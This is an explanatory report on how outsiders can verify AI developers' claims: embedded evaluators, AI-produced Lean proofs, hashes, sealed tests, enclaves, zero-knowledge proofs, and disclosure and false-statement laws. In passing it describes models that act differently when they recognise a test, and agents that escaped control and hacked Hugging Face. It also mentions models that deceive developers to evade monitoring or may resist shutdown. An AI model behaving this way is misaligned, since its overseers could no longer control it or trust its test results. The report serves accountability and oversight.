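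On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up such work. It had not yet decided what evaluators would see or how they would report.

The hardest part to agree on was what evaluators could publish. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, sources told Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over this as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened in some of the talks. Anthropic replied that the sources' description didn't fit all of its discussions, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked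 with. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The main terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
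|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | No prior approval. Anthropic can redact narrow categories, such as customer data, and METR can say what kind of material is missing |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews of biological risks | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
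| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models and alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had proposed.

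UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of arrangements at Anthropic, with only METR so far at the top. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the September promise, while OpenAI's arrangement with its evaluators falls well short. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak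 to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who has read about the case will hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward.

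Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This is useful because readers learn of the refusal and can draw their own conclusions from it.

Charnock and colleagues would go further, giving evaluators the same access as an employee who does similar work and requiring the developer to give a reason whenever it refuses a request. Evaluators would stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, if that failed, to the government. Charnock and colleagues also discuss unannounced assessments at times the evaluator chooses. A permanent evaluator that can open any week's records is close to the committed inspector of the inspection game, because the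 developer has to assume that any claim about its conduct may be checked.

### What "leads" would have to mean

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index and said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Outsiders can't check any of this, but an embedded evaluator could.

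The evaluator would first need the definition of "leads" and a list of the work in the other 74 per cent. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks out of 100, and each of these would take a researcher 2 hours, while each of the others would take 10. Claude leads 26 per cent of the tasks but only 52 of 792 hours, or about 7 per cent of the work. Abandoned tasks also matter, because leaving out Claude's failures would raise its share of the rest.

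The ratings are another weak point because Anthropic used its own models to make them, which it acknowledged. Suppose Claude actually leads 15 per cent of tasks. A rating model that correctly labels 90 per cent of those, but mislabels 15 per cent of the others as led by Claude, would produce a figure of 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.15, or about 26 per cent. An evaluator could detect an error of that size by having people read the full logs of 200 randomly chosen tasks and rate them without seeing the model's ratings. The standard error on a share of 26 per cent would be about 3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 26 per cent from 15. The evaluator should apply the same rules to tasks from February, in case a change in the definition or the rating model explains some of the rise.

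Interviews would show what human supervision involved. A researcher who rejects most of Claude's plans is still doing the thinking, however the task is logged. METR concluded in its November study that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Claude could still be leading a quarter of the tasks if they are the less important ones or depend on human correction. The evaluator also can't guess whether Anthropic would be tempted to overstate or understate the figure, because a high one impresses investors and a low one keeps the company further from the thresholds in its own safety policy.

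### Who pays, and who chooses

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that set minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Under the letter's conditions, an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developers, should not belong to or answer to them, and must not be paid based on its findings. Accenture fails the first condition because of the joint business group. Anthropic seems to accept the concern about payment, at least in part, since it said that in the long term the money should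 come from pooled or government sources.

METR takes donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, but David Sacks and other critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also uses the developers' models for free and can do little without their cooperation, and developers may not invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh review. METR's verdict on Anthropic's February report shows that it will criticise developers it depends on, though nobody outside can know what it might have published if it had not needed them. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down.

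When developers choose their evaluators, honest mistakes are enough to produce a misleading record. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one evaluator's tests, and a developer hires five evaluators but publishes only a favourable report. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, even though every evaluator reported honestly. If evaluators recorded each engagement in a public register before starting work, outsiders would be able to see which reports were missing.

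Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees company accountants, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

Several American states have begun to write laws for independent verification organisations, which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating whoever pays from whoever evaluates, and having another body decide who qualifies as an evaluator. Each finding would apply only to a stated version of a system in a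 stated use, so a new version would need a new evaluation. Lawmakers, not the evaluators, would decide which risks need verification. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedded evaluation will make it normal to assess AI on the developers' terms. They also think the field focuses too much on catastrophes at a few companies and neglects the systems that employers and other organisations already use.

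Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because METR's access depends on company policy. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the arrangement as far short of the independence standards that apply to bank examiners.

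A pooled fund would make evaluators less dependent on developers' money, but evaluators would still need to see developers' secrets, which the developers fear they will carry to a rival. The measures under discussion in October included having company staff watch embedded teams at work, which may discourage employees from speaking freely. Another was to bar an evaluator's embedded staff from working at a second developer at the same time. This would make it harder to compare developers, and with so few qualified evaluators, it might leave some companies with none.

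## Proofs that keep the model secret

Developers fear that evaluators who see their secrets will take them to a rival. But developers can still prove some claims without showing anyone the model's weights.

| Method | What goes in | What the verifier sees | What it proves | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formally checked mathematics | A theorem and its proof, written as code | All the code | The theorem follows from standard axioms | How the model found the proof, and how often it failed |
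| Hash commitment (publishing a file's fingerprint before the file) | A file and a random number | The fingerprint now, the file later | The file hasn't changed in between | Whether its contents are true |
| Sealed test (an exam with secret questions) | A model and the questions | The score, the logs and a sample of the questions | The model got that score on questions fixed in advance | The honesty of the organisers |
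| Secure enclave (a locked area of a chip) | Encrypted weights and questions | The score and the chip's signature | The agreed software tested the stated model | The chip's maker and the chip's physical security |
| Zero-knowledge proof (evidence about a secret calculation) | The weights and the questions | The answers and a short proof | The stated model gave those answers | Whether the questions measure anything useful |

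### Mathematics that software can check

A proof can take years to find and far less time to check, so a developer can publish it and keep the model that wrote it secret. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes the theorem and every step of the argument as code, and the software rejects any step that doesn't follow. An author can skip a step with the keyword "sorry" or assume something by adding an axiom, so whoever checks the proof also has to confirm that it uses neither.

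OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, claims that the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify the Lean version. The Lean code compiled, and NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that few mathematicians believe the result is wrong. Several mathematicians found the 166-page written proof almost unreadable.

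The code supports the theorem, but not necessarily those 166 pages. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with a simple example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and the code compiled. Someone who knew only that it had compiled might think the original proof was sound.

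Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one place, the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function to bound the result, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. In another, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The theorem is much better supported than the paper, which still needs ordinary peer review.

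Compiled code is also no evidence of where an idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's own tools. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Buckmaster says, in an account quoted by Willison, that he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their sessions and got no answer. Settling the question would require OpenAI's training records and logs.

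### The 722 manuscripts and later claims

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says an internal model produced them and promises more Lean proofs as it obtains them. In late November Infobae reported in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof.

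The rest depend on human readers, and the first corrections came within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two that relied on it. It also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit.

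Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

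Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. OpenAI released statistics on how many problems it had attempted, which give a rough success rate. A list of the failures would show what kinds of problem the model can't solve, which customers also need to know when deciding whether to rely on it.

Lean confirms only that the code proves the theorem as written at the top of the file. Somebody still has to confirm that this is the theorem people care about, and that became the main dispute over OpenAI's next claim. On 26 October the company announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, is mathematically sound, which would be half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five outside physicists kept the 1,147-page written proof private while they assessed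 it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November the committee said they were satisfied that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but not the written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully.

The committee has since released the written proof as well. A critic's blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says that the proof does not solve half of the prize problem. The post also objects that OpenAI described a related construction as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, although the construction has no Higgs field. The critic had only looked through the material, so others may yet answer these objections. Running the code again won't answer them, because they are about what the theorems mean.

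Within a day, outsiders had checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis proof that Alpöge produced with Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified it on 21 November. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and other programs then checked the proof itself, which runs to about 17 million lines. Alpöge says he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps he doesn't yet fully understand, but outsiders have only his account of who did what.

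On 20 November, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Buckmaster also published a paper on Navier–Stokes, but its result is much less well established. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the Navier–Stokes proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released. Nobody outside the team had checked the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

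Formal checking would not have caught an earlier false claim about GPT-5. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the model had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, objected right away. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published work that he had missed. The solutions could all have been correct, but the claim that they were new was false, and anyone could refute it by reading the older papers. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

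### Committing to a result in advance

Most claims about AI can't be proved mathematically, but a developer can still prove that it hasn't changed what it claimed. To do so, it needs a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. The procedure has four steps.

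1. The developer writes its result in a file and adds a long random number, called a salt.
2. It publishes the file's hash.
3. Later it publishes the file, including the salt.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again and see whether it matches.

The salt is there because results are often easy to guess. If the file contained only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, a rival could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

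*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) applies the same steps to AI models that grade other models' answers. Each grader commits to a score before the source of the answer is revealed. The paper's evidence that graders favour certain developers is weak and comes from a pilot with 58 questions, but the commitment would rule out such favouritism however large it is.

A matching hash is no evidence that the file's contents are true. A developer could also publish hashes of twenty different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, outsiders can insist on a numbered list of the hashes and count every unrevealed forecast as wrong.

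Commitments could also help in disputes about priority. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had published a hash of their draft in August, they could have proved in September how far they had got, without revealing their approach in the meantime. The hash would not have shown whether OpenAI had seen the draft.

### Sealed tests and spot checks

Hashes also let outsiders audit a test whose questions are secret. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test modelled on supervised exams for people and presents a prototype. The organisers prepare unpublished questions and publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance. Every model then runs in an identical sealed environment that logs all inputs and outputs. Afterwards the organisers reveal a random selection of the questions, so that others can compare them with the hashes and look for leaks. In each round they replace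 some of the questions, and they never reuse one they have made public.

If the model runs on the developer's servers, as in ARC Prize's tests, the developer could read the questions, whereas running it on the organisers' machines requires them to hold the weights. Wohnig and colleagues propose dividing the organisers' work among many validators, who would lose standing if others caught them cheating.

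When a developer runs a test itself, outsiders can check a sample of its log. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has logged 10,000 results and altered 5 per cent of them, and that rerunning a result always reveals an alteration. One random check misses the alterations with a probability of 0.95, and n checks all miss with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. For 59 checks,

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95,

so they catch at least one altered result about 95 per cent of the time. The answer would be practically the same for a log of a million results.

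The developer must commit to the whole log before anyone chooses the sample, or it could correct the chosen entries first. It can do this with a single hash, made by hashing every entry and then hashing the results in pairs until only one is left. To open one of 10,000 entries, it then has to reveal only that entry and about 14 intermediate hashes.

If the developer had altered only 1 per cent of the results, the outsider would catch it with 59 checks about 45 per cent of the time, and would need 299 checks to get back to 95 per cent. With a single altered result, the chance of finding it in 59 checks would be about 0.6 per cent. Spot checks suit test scores, because altering 5 per cent of the results can move a score by at most 5 points and smaller changes hardly matter. They suit safety claims less well, since one altered record could hide the only serious incident. They also can't reveal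 a run that the developer never logged.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can hold both the model and the questions during a sealed test, so the developer and the tester don't have to reveal them to each other. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The developer and the tester first agree on the testing software. The chip loads the software and signs a statement of its hash, called an attestation, with a key whose security depends on the manufacturer. Once both sides have checked the attestation, the developer sends encrypted weights and the tester sends encrypted questions, which only the enclave can decrypt. The enclave then releases the score, with signed hashes of the weights, the questions and the testing software.

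In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that confidential computing slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7 per cent. The largest model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, showed almost no slowdown.

But the method relies on the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including attestation keys, which an attacker could use to forge the chip's signature. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has in its own data centre. A test in a neutral data centre would be harder to fake, but the developer would then have to worry about staff there stealing its weights.

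### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it or requiring anyone to trust a chip. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model on the agreed questions and computes a proof that those weights produce those answers. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment and the questions, then marks the answers as usual. South and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models using zkSNARKs*, used this method to certify how well models with secret weights perform on public data. Pardasani and Singh point out that such proofs can stop a developer from secretly using a larger model to get a better score.

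The computation these proofs require limits their use. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. At that size, proving one complete run took just under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. A test of 500 questions, with one such proof for each, would take about 125 hours on the same equipment. Leading developers' models are probably much larger, though developers rarely disclose their size, and an agent that works on a task for hours produces far more text for a proof to cover. For now, enclaves are more practical for testing such models.

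### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if a developer proves that a given model passed a safety test in a specific harness, the test might be a poor measure of safety. For example, if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its score is misleading even though the proof is valid.

The developer might also sell a different model from the one it tested. Customers could guard against this by asking for the same evidence for the answers they buy. If the model runs in an enclave, each answer can carry a signed hash of the weights, which the customer compares with the hash in the test result. Zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation to attach to every answer, but customers could ask for them on a random sample of past answers. If the developer had used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of its answers, 59 such requests would expose it about 95 per cent of the time, as in the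 spot check.

Customers can also compare the answers statistically, which requires no help from the developer if the model is open. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's original weights. For a closed model, an evaluator would have to collect reference answers during the official test and compare them with the answers customers get later.

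Matching weights aren't enough to verify a claim about safeguards. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, so a hash of the weights might not distinguish the product with strict filters from the one with some restrictions lifted. The hash would also have to cover the filters and instructions used with the model.

Nor can any of these methods show that a developer has no better model that it left untested.

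## Laws on disclosure, audits and false statements

A developer can use a technical proof to support a claim, but it doesn't have to prove anything unfavourable to itself unless someone compels it to. Lawmakers can require a developer to publish information, report it to an authority or admit an auditor, and they can penalise false statements. Publication and reporting still give outsiders the developer's own account, while an auditor can look for what that account leaves out. A penalty deters a developer only if someone is likely to discover the false statement.

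| Law | Who is covered | What they must show | Who can check it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework, summaries of risk tests, serious incidents | The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A safety framework, serious incidents | The Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
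| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Their assessments of catastrophic risk | Independent auditors, every year | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want official status as verifiers | Expertise, independence and documented methods | The Government Operations Agency | By 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Their registration | The Government Operations Agency | By 2029 |
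| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Technical documents, risk tests, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The maximum penalties vary widely. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion just for giving the Commission misleading answers.

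### What developers have to publish

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

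SB 53 gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but the developer decides what to promise and can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic could therefore have lawfully dropped its promise to pause even if that promise had been in its SB 53 framework. That framework is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Calvin criticised it as weaker. Any developer has a reason to promise little in the framework it writes for the regulator and put more ambitious commitments in another document, because breaking those commitments wouldn't violate the framework.

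A developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, no later than the day it releases a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. If xAI released a model like Grok 4 without such a report today, it would risk a penalty, assuming the model was trained with enough computing power for the law to apply. But outsiders can't rerun the tests from a summary. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years.

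A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to someone else, and access for evaluation doesn't count. The public may therefore learn nothing from these reports about a model that a company uses only for its own research, the kind of model that worried Mills's sources.

### What they report in confidence

Large developers have to assess the risks of using models internally. They send summaries, normally every three months, to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. An official California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, and that legislators removed this provision late in the process.

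They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The California definition covers death or injury caused by theft of the weights or loss of control, and any catastrophic risk that comes about. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers in California must report these incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York allows 72 hours for its incident reports.

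The attack on Hugging Face may not have met this definition. It caused no reported injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe enough. A company may therefore not have to report an incident that alarmed it enough to pause training.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, which gives authorities another source of information. Companies may not punish staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. It may therefore do little for Balesni and Korbak, who believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, though other employment laws could still protect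 them.

### The rule against false statements

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misdescribing their compliance with their own frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It therefore roughly separates deliberate falsehoods from honest errors, although a sincere statement can still violate it if the developer had no reasonable basis for it.

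SB 53's rule against false statements doesn't cover most claims about capabilities. An inflated mathematics score would be covered only if it had some bearing on catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue under the rule, so a rival that discovers a false safety claim can do no more than pass on the evidence.

The same late amendments that added the good-faith exemption cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. Suppose a false safety claim is worth $10 million to a developer and the fine is the only consequence of exposure. By the inspection game's formula, a $10 million fine deters the claim if the chance of exposure is at least 10/(10 + 10), or 50 per cent. A $1 million fine requires a chance of at least 10/(10 + 1), or 91 per cent. The chance needed is lower in practice because exposure also damages trust in the developer,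 but the fine alone can't deter much unless regulators catch nearly everybody.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that penalising false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is a real danger in interviews and voluntary reports, where companies can lawfully stay silent. It matters less for a model on sale, because the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Laws that penalise false statements should therefore also require some disclosures.

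Selective statements, like the one about the pace of research in Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, are harder to judge. To use the rule against Anthropic, the Attorney General would have to show that leaving out the company's private doubt made the statement materially misleading about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could reply that it made the statement in good faith.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

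The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

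OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified it in the system card. There it wrote that the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the original wording was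 clear.

The good-faith exemption may give OpenAI only limited protection. It applies to false or misleading statements and doesn't mention failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't would not be a complete defence. But a court might well accept OpenAI's reading if the wording were ambiguous, and other developers would then have a reason to write vague frameworks.

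The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to have become public. Still, the complaint shows that binding frameworks make some challenges easy to bring. A small watchdog could compare two published documents without access to the model, though the comparison couldn't settle the question of autonomy.

### Suits under older laws

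California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53.

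Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's allegations give only one side, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over the records needed to check them.

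Even a government with legal powers may have to wait for evidence. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, but he complains that OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab had identified. Anthropic's models had also hacked outside organisations. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Bonta said in September that his team was looking very closely at both companies.

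The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counts each misleading communication as a violation, 400 of them could match SB 53's $1 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over ChatGPT's effects on users, including children. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) says the claims include product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. Florida later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted the injunction, OpenAI would have to accept outside oversight to continue that work, even if legislators had not passed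 an audit law.

### When a rival can sue

In the United States, the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a business sue a competitor for a false or misleading statement of fact in its advertising, including one about an AI model's capabilities. The business can sue only if the statement matters to buyers and has harmed its sales or reputation. "Our model solves 80 per cent of these problems" is a factual claim that a court could test, while "Our most exciting model yet" is ordinary boasting.

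Many of the disputed claims would fall outside these requirements. A post about an unreleased model may not count as advertising, since nobody can buy the model, and a rival would struggle to show which customers it had lost. A lawsuit would also let the accused developer ask for the rival's test records. The developers argued over o3, ARC-AGI-3 and Mythos in posts and interviews, but none of those disputes appears to have led to a false-advertising suit between them.

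The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices and can bring a case without having lost customers itself. It expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they advertise it. In 2025 it accused Workado, a small company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98 per cent accuracy when independent testing had found 53 per cent on general text. Workado agreed to an order that bars unsupported accuracy claims. The case was simple because anyone could test the product. The same rule applies to a leading developer's claims to customers, but checking claims about internal models would require the developer's records.

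### What changed when Anthropic went public

Securities law allows much larger damages and gives more people a reason to look for false statements. Investors can sue a private company for fraud, but they generally have to prove that it meant to deceive them or was reckless. The Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for a material misstatement in the registration documents for a share offering, even if it made an honest mistake. The usual legal protection for forecasts also doesn't cover a company's first public offering.

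Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026. Suppose a false statement about its safeguards in its registration documents came to light, and the shares lost 10 per cent of their offering price as a result. Buyers could then claim up to $8.1 billion, or 8,100 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. Lawyers who bring such cases for a group of investors usually take a share of what they recover, so in the inspection game this liability raises both the penalty for bluffing and the reward for exposing a bluff.

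Omitting a risk can be expensive, so companies list every risk they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that models could "resist shutdown" and pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors it couldn't guarantee its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A company would include such warnings whether it thought disaster likely or only wanted protection from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic believes.

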